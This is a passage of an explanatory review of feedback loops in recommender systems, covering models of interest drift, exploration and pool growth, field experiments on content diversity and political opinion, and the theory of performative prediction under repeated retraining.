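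o_{t+1} = 0.15·o_0 + 0.70·o_t + 0.15·p_t.

For a fixed position p, this is the linear case with k = −0.3, so the opinion settles. The news service shows the position with the higher click rate so far in 95% of cases, and the other position in 5%. A reader who starts at 0.3 ends up around 0.6 on average if the service comes to show mostly positive articles, and around −0.3 if it comes to show mostly negative ones. If articles were chosen by coin toss, the average would be 0.15.

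Here the recommender has a large effect and can even move the reader to the other side of the issue, but the reader's attachment to the initial opinion limits how far the opinion moves. A later paper, *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025), describes the result of Rossi and colleagues as a loop that accelerated radicalisation, which is a fair description of the direction of the change. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) proves more generally that if users always keep enough weight on their initial tastes, their profile converges exponentially fast to a single stationary point.

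### When items resemble each other

Jiang and colleagues name two main limitations. Interests are hidden, so studying degeneracy in practice would require a good proxy for them. Their model also follows only one user and treats items and users as independent. In the model, starting to watch chess videos doesn't make someone more interested in chess books, and friends don't influence a user's interests.

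In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, researchers at Facebook and Harvard, address the earlier theory's assumption that items are independent. They also criticise that theory for assuming that the user sees each item infinitely often, without modelling how a recommender would choose it. Their model uses matrix factorisation, a common method that describes each item by a short list of numbers x and each user by a list u of the same length. The item's score is s = u·x, and the predicted probability that the user likes it is σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The recommender picks items at random, favouring high scores, and adjusts u after each reaction. Similar items have similar lists, so a reaction to one changes the scores of the others.

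The user's true probability of liking the item differs slightly from the prediction:

true probability = σ(s) + γ·α·r(s), with r(s) = 2.33·s·e^(−s²).

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the user's sensitivity to influence, and α is the smaller of σ(s) and 1 − σ(s), which keeps the result between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.5 and the score is 0.7, the recommender predicts a 67% chance that the user will like the item, but the true chance is 83%. The recommender raises the score to match, and the user's chance of liking the item rises with it. When the score is negative, the user is less likely to like the item than predicted, so the score falls further.

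Kalimeris and colleagues prove that if the items vary enough to cover every direction in the feature space, this process has only one resting point, u = 0, where every item has a 50% chance of being liked. From any other start, the length of u increases with every expected update, so the system moves away from the resting point. They leave open how fast it moves.

Their model differs most from the click model in speed, because the function r shrinks quickly as opinions get stronger. At a score of 3, the gap between the true and predicted probabilities is only about 0.002 percentage points. In the simplest case, with a single item described by the number 1, γ = 0.5 and a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 1, a score that starts at 0.5 reaches 3 after roughly 8,000 updates, 4 after about 12 million and 5 after about 170 billion. In the click model, a strong interest grows by almost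 δ every time the item is shown. A proof that interests never settle can therefore cover anything from a rapid runaway to a change too slow for anyone to notice.

Kalimeris and colleagues also claim that if the items' features are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, every non-zero score keeps its sign and moves further from zero. Their proof works only if there are exactly as many items as features, but real recommenders have far more items. The claim fails, for example, for three items with two features each, spaced evenly around a circle. A slightly positive score for one item can turn negative as the user moves towards another. The result about the length of u doesn't depend on this claim.

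Curmei and colleagues object instead to the causal assumption in the formula above, that a user's true liking depends on the recommender's own score. In reality, people react to what they see, and a recommender could change its estimate without affecting anyone's taste.

In simulations with artificial items, film ratings and song ratings, Kalimeris and colleagues found that the predicted probabilities moved towards 1 for items with positive scores and towards 0 for the rest. They also made one type of content rare, to represent problematic material. Even when it made up only 0.1% of the items, an interested user became steadily more likely to see it, because ordinary items with similar features led the recommendations towards it.

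Finally, the researchers ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They identified users for whom, over a week, more than 25% of the videos shown were likely to contain borderline nudity, which the platform's rules allowed. They multiplied the scores of these videos by 0.1 for one group of 37,000 such users and left the scores unchanged for a second group of the same size. Over three weeks, the first group saw progressively less of this content, and its overall interaction with videos, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%.

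The experiment tested a remedy and didn't measure whether users' interests had changed. If users had developed a strong taste for these videos, one might expect interaction to fall after the cut. It rose slightly, which fits better with a recommender that had been showing them more of these videos than they wanted, although other videos may have been better at attracting likes and comments.

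## Which recommender designs speed up or slow down this drift?

If a user's interest in an item grows with every showing, a recommender that keeps showing the item can affect only how long the drift takes. Jiang and colleagues examine three factors: how accurately the recommender predicts the user's interests, how much it explores, and how fast new items join the candidate pool (the items it can show).

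### Accuracy and the surfacing assumption

Jiang and colleagues begin with a recommender that knows exactly how interested the user currently is in every item and always shows the items with the highest interest. They argue that this perfectly accurate, greedy recommender causes the fastest degeneration if their "surfacing assumption" holds. This assumption is that, after some time, the items with ever-growing interest fill the top places in the user's ranking, in order of growth rate. From then on, the user's favourites are also the items whose interest grows fastest, so showing them moves the user's interests as quickly as possible.

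The assumption can easily fail. Suppose interest in clip A starts at 2 and grows by 1% per showing, while interest in clip B starts at 1 and grows by 2%. If the user sees both equally often, B overtakes A after 71 showings each. But if the recommender can show only one clip at a time, the greedy design always shows A, so B never catches up. Jiang and colleagues expect greedy choice to cause rapid drift even when the assumption fails, because items the user already likes tend to get clicks, which raise interest further.

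### Five recommenders in a simulation

To compare designs, Jiang and colleagues simulated one user and 100 items, with five items on screen at each of 5,000 steps. The user follows the click rule from the previous section, in which each item has its own step size δ, at most 0.01 in either direction. Initial interests lie between −1 and 1. They averaged the results over 30 runs for five recommenders:

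- **Random** picks five items at random.
- **Oracle** picks the five items with the highest current interest.
- **Optimal Oracle** picks the five items with the highest δ.
- **UCB** (upper confidence bound) scores each item by its click rate so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the item gets more showings. It picks the five highest scores, except that items the user has never seen go first.
- **Thompson sampling** keeps a probability distribution for each item's click rate, draws one random value from each distribution and picks the five highest draws. The distributions start flat and become narrower as evidence comes in.

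Real platforms couldn't build either oracle, because they can't observe interest or δ. UCB and Thompson sampling need only the record of clicks. Both are standard methods for "bandit" problems, which involve choosing repeatedly among options with unknown success rates.

UCB explores more persistently. Suppose that after 1,000 steps, clip A has 400 clicks from 500 showings and clip B has 25 from 50. At step t, the UCB bonus for an item with n showings is

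√( 2 ln(1 + t ln² t) / n ).

A's score is 0.80 + 0.21 = 1.01 and B's is 0.50 + 0.66 = 1.16, so UCB ranks B higher even though users click it less often. Under Thompson sampling, B's draw would beat A's less than once in 10,000 tries.

Interests degenerated fastest under the Optimal Oracle, by a wide margin, followed by the Oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and Random. According to an approximation in the paper's appendix, a recommender that sticks to a fixed set of items moves the user's interests by about √(Σδ²) per step in the long run, where the sum runs over that set. This comes to 0.021 for the five largest δ out of 100, and 0.013 for five typical items with positive δ, roughly the kind of set the Oracle settles on. For Random, the approximation gives only about 0.003, because each item appears in just 5% of steps.

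Jiang and colleagues also state, incorrectly, that the Optimal Oracle maximises clicks in the long run. A high δ means that the user's reactions move interest strongly, in either direction. If the user starts out mildly disliking an item with a high δ, they usually don't click on it and the dislike deepens, yet the Optimal Oracle keeps showing it. Jiang and colleagues report that interests ran to both extremes under this recommender.

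### Why a little noise speeds up the drift

In another test, Jiang and colleagues made the Oracle less accurate by adding a random number between −ε and ε to every interest before each ranking. They used values of ε from 0 to 10 and ran the simulation for 20,000 steps. A little noise made the drift faster than under the exact Oracle, but further increases slowed it down.

As in the example of clips A and B, the Oracle without noise mostly stays with items that started near the top, even if interest in them grows slowly. A little noise gives other items a few showings, and those with a large δ can then overtake the original favourites. This helps make the surfacing assumption true. With a lot of noise, the choice is close to random, and showings are spread too thinly for interest in any item to grow quickly.

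But even a lot of noise only postpones the drift. Noise can reverse the order of two items only if the user's interest in them differs by less than 2ε. Since interests in this model grow without limit, the leading items eventually get too far ahead for noise to matter. With ε = 10 they need a lead of 20, which takes at least 2,000 showings at 0.01 each, so the delay takes up much of a 20,000-step simulation.

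The errors of real recommenders also differ from this noise. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, studied 8.5 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days in 2025. Some kept a frozen version of the recommender while the rest received each improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements moved viewing from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones. Aridor and colleagues propose that a weaker recommender falls back on hits when it has too little data about other titles. If so, making a recommender less accurate would mostly make it recommend more hits instead of adding the random variety in the simulation. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone's interests became more extreme.

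### Larger and growing pools

Jiang and colleagues also varied the pool from 10 to 10,000 items. Larger pools slowed the drift under Random, UCB and Thompson sampling. With 10,000 items, UCB needs 2,000 steps to show everything once. After 20,000 steps the average item has been shown only ten times, which can change interest by at most 0.1. Larger pools sped up the drift under both oracles, however. For the Optimal Oracle, this is because the five largest δ average about 0.0045 in a pool of 10 and almost 0.01 in a pool of 10,000.

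A large pool of items only delays the drift if its size is fixed, so Jiang and colleagues recommend a growing one. They argue from the pigeonhole principle, which implies that some item must repeat when there are more showings than items. The total number of showings grows in proportion to time. If the pool grows more slowly than that, they conclude, at least one item must appear infinitely often, and in the worst case the user's interest in it degenerates.

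This is correct for a fixed pool but not for every slowly growing one. Suppose a new item arrives at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and a recommender with one slot always shows the newest. Each item is then shown only a finite number of times. The principle still proves that the average number of showings per item grows without limit, so no fixed cap can hold for all items. The conclusion therefore stands, because Jiang and colleagues measure degeneracy in infinite pools by the item in which interest has moved furthest. To keep every item's showings under a fixed cap, a recommender needs a pool that grows at least linearly.

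The experiments used pools of about 100 + 5t^η items at step t, for η = 0 (a fixed pool), 0.5 and 1, over 10,000 steps and 10 runs. Both oracles degenerated at every growth rate, since they could keep recommending the same items. Thompson sampling degenerated at η = 0.5 but not at η = 1. Random and UCB degenerated only with the fixed pool, although UCB's curve still rose slightly at η = 0.5.

"Stopped" describes only those 10,000 steps. For Random we can calculate how often an item from the original pool appears on average. In the previous section, an interest with δ = 0.01 took 635 showings to grow from 0.5 to 5, so the last column gives the time needed for that many:

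| Growth of pool | Items after 10,000 steps | Showings of an original item by then | Steps until 635 showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (η = 0) | 100 | 500 | 12,700 |
| Square root (η = 0.5) | 600 | 128 | about 140,000 |
| Linear (η = 1) | 50,100 | 6 | about 10²⁷⁷ |

Square-root growth therefore delays the drift roughly elevenfold, while linear growth stops it for all practical purposes.

It's less clear how this applies to a real feed. Platforms constantly receive new videos, but an "item" in the model can also be a whole category, and the number of categories hardly grows. If the interest that drifts is in football in general, new clips don't add items in the sense the argument depends on, and a rule against showing any clip twice wouldn't limit how much football a user sees.

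### What exploration costs

Jiang and colleagues recommend continuous random exploration together with a pool that grows at least linearly, but they don't measure how much relevance this sacrifices. In their simulation the loss would be large, because the user clicks about half of what Random shows, while the share clicked under the Oracle starts at around 72% and approaches 100%.

Production systems explore far more cautiously. On Facebook Watch, Mahajan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *PIE*, used Thompson sampling to find creators whom a user might like but hadn't watched before. Videos from these creators made up about 6% of what the exploration groups saw. The researchers also trained one version of the recommender with the resulting data and one without, which gave four groups:

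| Exploratory videos in the feed | Recommender trained on exploration data | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Baseline |
| Yes | No | −0.53% |
| No | Yes | +0.28% |
| Yes | Yes | No significant change |

Exploration measurably worsened results, but learning from it roughly offset this within the four-week test. Users did best when they saw no exploratory videos themselves but had a recommender that had learned from other people's reactions to them. With both exploration and learning, the number of strong connections, meaning repeated engagement with the same creator, rose by 3.5%.

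Some of the benefits may take longer to appear. In *PinEqualizer*, Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran a long-term test at Pinterest that comes close to a field trial of pool growth. One group saw only content that existed when the test began. The other also got new content, but the researchers removed an equal amount at random so that both pools stayed the same size. They report that the long-term gain in retention from new content outweighed the short-term loss from exploring it. They also reduced the exploration needed by correcting the ranking model's bias towards older content. For example, they randomly hid items' past engagement figures during training so that the model relied more on the content itself.

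Most platform experiments last weeks, so their results may not hold up over longer periods. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with experts from 15 platforms, who largely agreed that long-run effects seldom have the opposite sign to short-run ones. Changes to content quality are one of the exceptions. The size of an effect can still change a great deal. In a YouTube experiment the paper cites, more varied home-page recommendations increased the number of people watching at least one video a day, and the effect kept growing for more than four months.

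Other work tries to reduce the engagement lost to exploration. *Where to Explore* (2025) places random items deep in the scroll, where users have passed over the top results, and reports that this preserved key engagement metrics. Li and Tuzhilin (2026), in *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?*, select items that are new to a user but close enough to familiar ones to arouse curiosity, whereas a bandit method selects items the platform is uncertain about, which may not make the user curious. The curiosity-based method increased clicks, views and time spent on a large Asian video platform.

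Bandit methods also depend on the system's own records. In *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that the existing exploration models on a Google short-video platform train on users' past moves between interests, so they remain inside the feedback loop. Their alternative uses one language model to propose new topics and another, trained on users' reactions, to choose among them. It showed a larger share of unfamiliar topics than the platform's other recommenders, and users responded better to its videos.

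A related Google system, which Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, increased both watch time and the number of topics users engaged with by 0.04% in a test lasting over 30 days. Videos on new topics got 41% fewer impressions than videos on known interests, but users were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they appeared. The researchers take this as evidence that the ranking model holds back good new material. However, the model may have let through only the strongest of these videos, in which case showing more of them would lower the viewing rate. The number of topics is also only a rough measure of drift, since a user can take up a new topic while an old interest keeps growing.

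### When exploration feeds the loop

Exploration can also change the user directly. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) simulates a platform that shows a random item every 18 steps, and the opinions of users who still click on recommendations shift suddenly in response.

A field experiment on a Chinese short-video platform suggests that a small disturbance can strengthen a real loop, much as a little noise did for the Oracle. For a week in 2022, the platform made a random group of users more likely to see a video of a celebrity telling them to go to sleep. The boost applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. and ended once a user had received one such video. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report that about 18% of this group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. That week, late-night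 use was 14.75% higher in the boosted group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content and corrected its estimate when those users responded to the reminders. Their feeds later showed more games, anime and sport and fewer videos about books and cars. But in the Facebook Watch experiment, one group's recommender did not use the new responses. This experiment had no such group, so it can't separate the effect of retraining from a change in the users' own habits.

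## Do recommenders in use narrow what people choose?

The simulations in earlier sections mostly predict narrowing, in which users become more alike or a few interests crowd out the rest. Evidence from real users is more mixed. Most measured effects are small, and some recommenders have made consumption more varied. "Narrow" can describe one person's choices or everyone's choices taken together, and one can narrow while the other widens.

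### Individual and collective diversity

Suppose four people each play four songs a week. Without a recommender, each person plays only their favourite song, and the four favourites are all different. Then a recommender suggests the same two hits to everyone, and each person plays each hit twice.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Different songs per person | 1 | 2 |
| Different songs in the whole group | 4 | 2 |
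| Chance that two plays by one person match | 100% | 50% |
| Chance that two plays from the whole group match | 25% | 50% |

For the last two rows, we draw the two plays at random and may draw the same one twice. The chance that both are of the same song equals the sum of the squared shares of all the songs, which economists call the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). Each person's listening has become more varied while the group's has become more concentrated, a combination researchers call the "diversity paradox". If people instead started with the two hits and a recommender then found each person a personal favourite, both changes would reverse.

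Barlacchi and colleagues looked for the paradox in their simulation of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening. After filtering, their data covered 1,021 Amazon customers and 1,448 items, and 366 Last.fm listeners and 9,254 artists. On each simulated day, a user makes as many choices as the real person made on that date. The user picks from the recommender's list of 20 items with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. Otherwise the user picks from a personal set of candidates, of which 40% are generally popular, 40% are the user's own past favourites and 20% are unfamiliar. Monthly retraining uses all the choices so far during the first year, and after that only the initial data and the latest twelve months.

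They compared results after two simulated years at adoption rates from 0 to 100%. On Last.fm, higher adoption made individual listening clearly more varied under all eight algorithms. On Amazon, individual purchases became only slightly more varied, and collective demand became more concentrated. Under the algorithm that concentrated demand most, purchases of coffee were 36% higher at 80% adoption than at 20%, while purchases of electrical outlets were 86% lower. Raising adoption from 0 to 100% more than doubled the average overlap between two Amazon customers' purchases under three algorithms, whereas the overlap on Last.fm rose by at most 15%.

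The paradox appeared in the Amazon data, but the individual effect was weak. Higher adoption left users with more varied consumption than lower adoption did, even though each user's diversity fell over time at every adoption rate. Barlacchi and colleagues go too far in calling the individual gains illusory because of that decline.

The measure itself may also explain part of the fall. It is a Gini coefficient of how unevenly a user's choices are spread over the items that user has already tried. Someone who plays ten songs once each scores 0. If they play five of those songs again the next month, along with five new ones, they have heard fifteen songs, but their score rises to 0.17 and they count as less diverse. As repeated choices accumulate, the score can rise even while the user keeps trying new items. It can also fall, indicating more diversity, when the user tries nothing new. Barlacchi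 and colleagues point out that one algorithm improved the score on Last.fm mainly by redistributing plays among artists the listeners already knew.

### Early evidence from MovieLens and Facebook

A study of real MovieLens users found a similar pattern years earlier (Nguyen, 2014). The researchers discarded each user's first 15 ratings and those from the following three months, partly because new users often rate films they saw before joining. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and used descriptive tags to measure how similar the films in a block were. Then they compared users who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks with users who had never taken any.

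Both groups rated a narrower range of films over time, but the range narrowed less for the group that followed recommendations. Nguyen suggests that tastes narrow naturally as they develop and that a recommender can slow this. However, users chose whether to follow recommendations, and those who did may already have been more open to unfamiliar films.

On Facebook, the question was whether people see news from the other side of politics. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, used data on 10.1 million US users. They classified a news story as liberal or conservative by the politics of the people who shared it, then tracked the share of stories from the opposing side at each stage before a click:

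| Share of political and other serious news from the opposing side | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| If it came from random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by friends | 23% | 34% |
| Seen in the feed | 22% | 33% |
| Clicked | 20% | 29% |

Bakshy and colleagues, who worked with Facebook's own data and published the summary on its research site, concluded that friends and clicks matter more than the ranking algorithm. This clearly holds for conservatives. Ranking reduced their relative chance of seeing an opposing story by 5%, and their own selection reduced the chance of clicking one by 17%. For liberals, the figures were 8% for ranking and 6% for clicking, so the algorithm had slightly more effect than their clicks. By far the largest drop for liberals came from their choice of friends, before any ranking.

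These numbers also cover only one period of a feedback loop that was already running. The feed ranks stories partly by what a person has done on Facebook before, so some of the ranking effect reflects earlier choices, which depended on earlier feeds.

### Bots that copy real viewers

Auditors often study YouTube with bots, automated accounts that click on whatever the site recommends. Some of these audits found politically biased recommendations. But we can't tell from a biased list whether the viewer would have watched something more or less extreme without it. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to make that comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*.

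Researchers took the viewing histories of 125 people from a US panel, 93 whose news viewing was mostly far-right and 32 whose news viewing was centrist. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that history, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history. The other three each followed a different rule: pick the top sidebar suggestion, a random sidebar suggestion, or a random homepage suggestion.

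For centrist viewers, the four bots ended up with similar videos. For far-right viewers, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than the bot that copied the person, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing on YouTube mostly reflects users' own preferences and that the recommender, if anything, moderates it.

The experiment is good evidence that blindly following YouTube's recommendations did not, on average, lead these accounts to more extreme videos. It's weaker evidence about what people prefer. The real histories come from people who saw YouTube's recommendations, so the videos credited to "preference" include some that the recommender suggested. Bots also have no opinions that a video could change, so the design can't detect the echo chamber effect that Jiang and colleagues modelled. YouTube changed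 its algorithm in 2019 to reduce viewing of borderline content, so we can't tell from the results whether earlier accusations of radicalisation were right.

A second experiment tested how quickly the recommender adjusts when a viewer starts watching different videos. After watching 30 far-right videos, bots switched to videos from a centrist viewer's history. Far-right suggestions disappeared from the sidebar after another 30 to 40 videos, though a few remained on the homepage after 90. When the bots started with 120 far-right videos, the homepage took longer to adjust but the sidebar did not. This suggests that sidebar recommendations, at least, adapt fairly quickly to a change in what a user watches.

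### Randomised experiments

Randomly assigning people to different recommenders avoids the self-selection that was a problem in the MovieLens study. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, did this with podcasts for about 900,000 Spotify users in seventeen countries. One group received recommendations based on their music listening, and the other received the most popular podcasts in their demographic group. Personalisation increased listening, but it made each user's podcasts less varied and the podcasts of all users together more varied. This is the opposite of the diversity paradox, as one would expect when the alternative is giving everyone in a demographic group the same popular podcasts.

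In the Netflix experiment from the previous section, both kinds of diversity rose slightly. Aridor and colleagues report that subscribers with the continually improved recommender played 1.2% more distinct titles than those with the frozen version. The HHI fell by 5.7% for recommendations but only 1.2% for plays. All of the researchers worked at Netflix. They compared a good recommender with a slightly older one, so the experiment can't detect any narrowing that both versions cause.

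*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) compares Netflix's recommender with alternatives, using a statistical model of viewers' choices. The model implies that random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16% and barely increase diversity. Recommending the most popular titles would reduce engagement by 12%, an older matrix factorisation system would reduce it by 4%, and both would greatly reduce diversity. These figures are estimates, although the researchers checked the model against an experiment that varied how often people saw different categories.

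The strongest recent evidence that a feed changes its users comes from an experiment on X, formerly Twitter. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 US users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The experiment ran for about seven weeks in 2023, without X's involvement. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of views about policy and current events. Of these users, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The algorithm had no detectable effect on party identification or on hostility between the parties.

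Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm leads some users to follow conservative activists, whose posts they keep seeing after it is switched off. Consistent with this, the chronological feeds of people who had been switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had not.

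This could also explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election, found no effect on political attitudes. That study only tested switching the algorithm off, and by then the algorithm may already have shaped whom people followed. This also casts doubt on how Bakshy and colleagues separate the effect of friends from that of ranking, since a feed may have influenced the network they count as the user's choice.

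The explanation is plausible but not certain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from those who kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but not for unrecorded ones such as personality. The data on followed accounts for this group cover only 556 people. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the effects on opinions are small by the usual conventions but appeared after only seven weeks, whereas people have used such feeds for years.

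A recommender can shift users' opinions without putting them in a filter bubble. For Democrats, the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3%, making their feeds more politically mixed. For Republicans and independents, the share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%. However, the algorithm promoted activists from the user's own side more strongly than those from the other side.

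### Why the studies disagree

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, argue that almost every paper defines a filter bubble differently, so the results aren't comparable. Even among the studies that measure variety directly, the answer depends on whose variety they measure and what they compare the recommender with:

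| Study | Compared with | One person's choices | Everyone's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlacchi and colleagues, Amazon simulation | No use of recommendations | Slightly more varied | More concentrated |
| Barlacchi and colleagues, Last.fm simulation | No use of recommendations | More varied | Little change |
| Nguyen, MovieLens | Users who ignored recommendations | Narrowed less | – |
| Holtz and colleagues, Spotify | Popular podcasts | Less varied | More varied |
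| Aridor and colleagues, Netflix | A slightly older recommender | Slightly more varied | Slightly more varied |

A personalised recommender can spread demand more widely than a list of hits does and still concentrate it more than people's own choices would, so the Spotify and Netflix results are consistent with the Amazon simulation.

Averages can also hide a serious problem in a small group. Stray and colleagues suggest that recommenders may have little effect on most people and a large effect on a few. In the YouTube panel, only about 1% of viewing histories were mostly far-right, so an average over all users would barely reflect them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues oversampled this group and found that the recommender moderated its viewing the most, which counts against the idea that YouTube's recommender draws people into more extreme videos, at least for political videos.

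Experiments of seven or eight weeks may be too short to detect a drift in users' interests. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, a mild interest became a near-certain click after 635 showings. Users of the Chinese video platform that Luo and colleagues studied see about 400 videos a day, of which about 4%, or 16, are about games. At the simulated speed, a mild interest in games would become extreme in about 40 days, and the experiments should be able to detect that. But the speed is an assumption, and a drift ten times slower would take more than a year.

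Stray and colleagues divide the loop into three links: what people engage with affects what they see, what they see affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with. They found some evidence for each link, often with small effects, but no study of real users that examined all three together with consistent measures. The X experiment comes closer because it links what people see to their opinions, the accounts they follow and what they see later. But followed accounts continue to fill a chronological feed even if nobody retrains a model, so we can't tell from the experiment how much retraining adds.

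The sleep reminder experiment offers better evidence that a recommender learned from data it had helped to create, although a change in users' own habits couldn't be ruled out. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of recommendations was 3.9% larger in the boosted group than in the control group, and books' share was 2.4% smaller. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in users' feeds before the experiment tended to gain the most. But the shifts are too small to make the average feed much narrower, since games went from 3.9% of recommendations to only about 4.1%.

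Running such experiments for longer would solve only part of the problem. Suppose a platform gives 10% of its users a new recommendation rule but trains one shared model on everybody's clicks. What the model learns from the treated users about which videos are popular also changes what the control group sees, so that effect cancels out when researchers compare the two groups. The comparison can show what the system learned about individual users, but it misses much of the loop that makes popular items more popular. The simulations avoid this problem because they compare whole populations, each with its own retrained model. To do the same on a real platform, researchers would have to separate the training data as well as the users, as the Facebook Watch test did when it trained one recommender with exploration data and another without.

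## If a model is retrained again and again, does it settle, and on what?

Mathematics can show where a feedback loop ends up after many rounds of retraining, if we assume how people respond to predictions.

Suppose that 40% of a group of patients will deteriorate if nobody acts. Doctors give more care to patients with higher predicted risk, and this care lowers the actual risk by 5 percentage points for every 10 points of predicted risk. The hospital trains its first model on older records, and the model correctly predicts 40%. Doctors respond, and only 20% deteriorate. The hospital retrains on the new records, so the second model predicts 20%. Doctors now do less, and 30% deteriorate. Later models predict 30%, 25%, 27.5% and so on, approaching 26.7%, where the prediction matches the rate that results from it.

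This example follows the rule

actual risk = stable part + β × predicted risk,

where the stable part is the risk if the prediction is zero, and β measures the feedback. If β is negative, the loop is self-defeating. If it's positive, the loop is self-reinforcing.

| Stable part | β | Successive predictions | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.25, 0.275 | 0.267 |
| 0.4 | −1 | 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0, 0.4 | Never |
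| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1, 0.15, 0.175, 0.188, 0.194 | 0.2 |

With β = −1, doctors respond twice as strongly. A prediction of 40% leads to so much care that nobody deteriorates. The next model therefore predicts no risk, and doctors stop the extra care. With β = 0.5, as when doctors withdraw treatment from patients they expect to die, a risk of 10% doubles to 20%.

### Stable points and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the general theory. Their central idea is the distribution map D(θ), which assigns to each model, described by its parameters θ, the distribution of cases and labels that results from deploying it. They assume that this map never changes, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on a case z, for example by the squared difference between prediction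 and label. The performative risk is a model's average loss on the data it induces:

PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ).

Their name for retraining is repeated risk minimisation. Each round finds the model with the lowest average loss on the data induced by the previous one:

θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ_t)} ℓ(z; θ).

A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged. A performative optimum is a model with the lowest performative risk, meaning the expected loss on the data that the model's own deployment would produce.

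The stable point and the performative optimum can differ. In the hospital example with β = −0.5, the stable point is 0.267, but with squared error the performative optimum is 0.325. If the hospital deployed a model that predicted 32.5%, about 24% of patients would deteriorate, so the model would overstate the risk. But its average squared error would be 0.189, compared with 0.196 at the stable point, because the extra care makes the outcome rarer and therefore easier to predict. Retraining doesn't reach this model because each round treats the latest data as fixed, so the next round would replace 32.5% with about 24%.

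### When retraining converges

The convergence condition of Perdomo and colleagues has three constants:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models' parameters differ by an amount Δ, the distributions they induce differ by at most εΔ. The distance between distributions is the "earth mover's" distance, the least average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
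- s is the smoothness of the loss (β in the original paper). It limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, meaning that the loss curves upwards like a bowl, with a curvature of at least γ everywhere.

If ε < γ/s, retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model. Changing the deployed model by Δ moves the data by at most εΔ, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most sεΔ. Because the loss is bowl-shaped with curvature γ, its lowest point then moves by at most (εs/γ)Δ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most ρ = εs/γ, which is below 1 when ε < γ/s.

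For the hospital example, ε is the absolute value of β and γ/s is 1, so the condition is that β lies between −1 and 1. Even when the condition holds, settling can be slow. With ρ = 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold, but with ρ = 0.9 the same reduction can take 66 rounds, or 66 years for a hospital that retrains once a year.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to settle if any of the conditions is dropped. For example, if the loss is a straight line instead of a bowl, its lowest point is always at one end of the allowed range. Retraining can then jump between the two ends forever, no matter how weak the feedback is.

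They also prove that every stable point lies close to every performative optimum if feedback is weak:

‖θ_optimal − θ_stable‖ ≤ 2L_z ε/γ.

The new constant L_z is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. In the hospital example with β = −0.5, L_z is 1 and γ is 2, so the bound is 0.5, which isn't much help on a scale from 0 to 1. The actual distance is 0.058.

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation based on 18,357 real credit records. Simulated applicants could game their scores by changing three of their ten recorded features. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants changed their features only slightly, but not when they changed them a lot. A slower method, which adjusts the model only slightly in each round, also converged in some cases where the theory gave no guarantee. So a system that falls outside the theory's guarantee may still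 be stable.

### Treatment thresholds

The convergence condition requires that small changes in the model have small effects, but many decisions use a cutoff. Suppose the hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk of 30% or more, and treatment lowers the risk from 40% to 20%. Then 40% of patients deteriorate when the model predicts a risk below 30%, and 20% do when it predicts 30% or more. No prediction matches its own result, so there is no stable point, and retraining on the latest data makes the prediction alternate between 40% and 20%.

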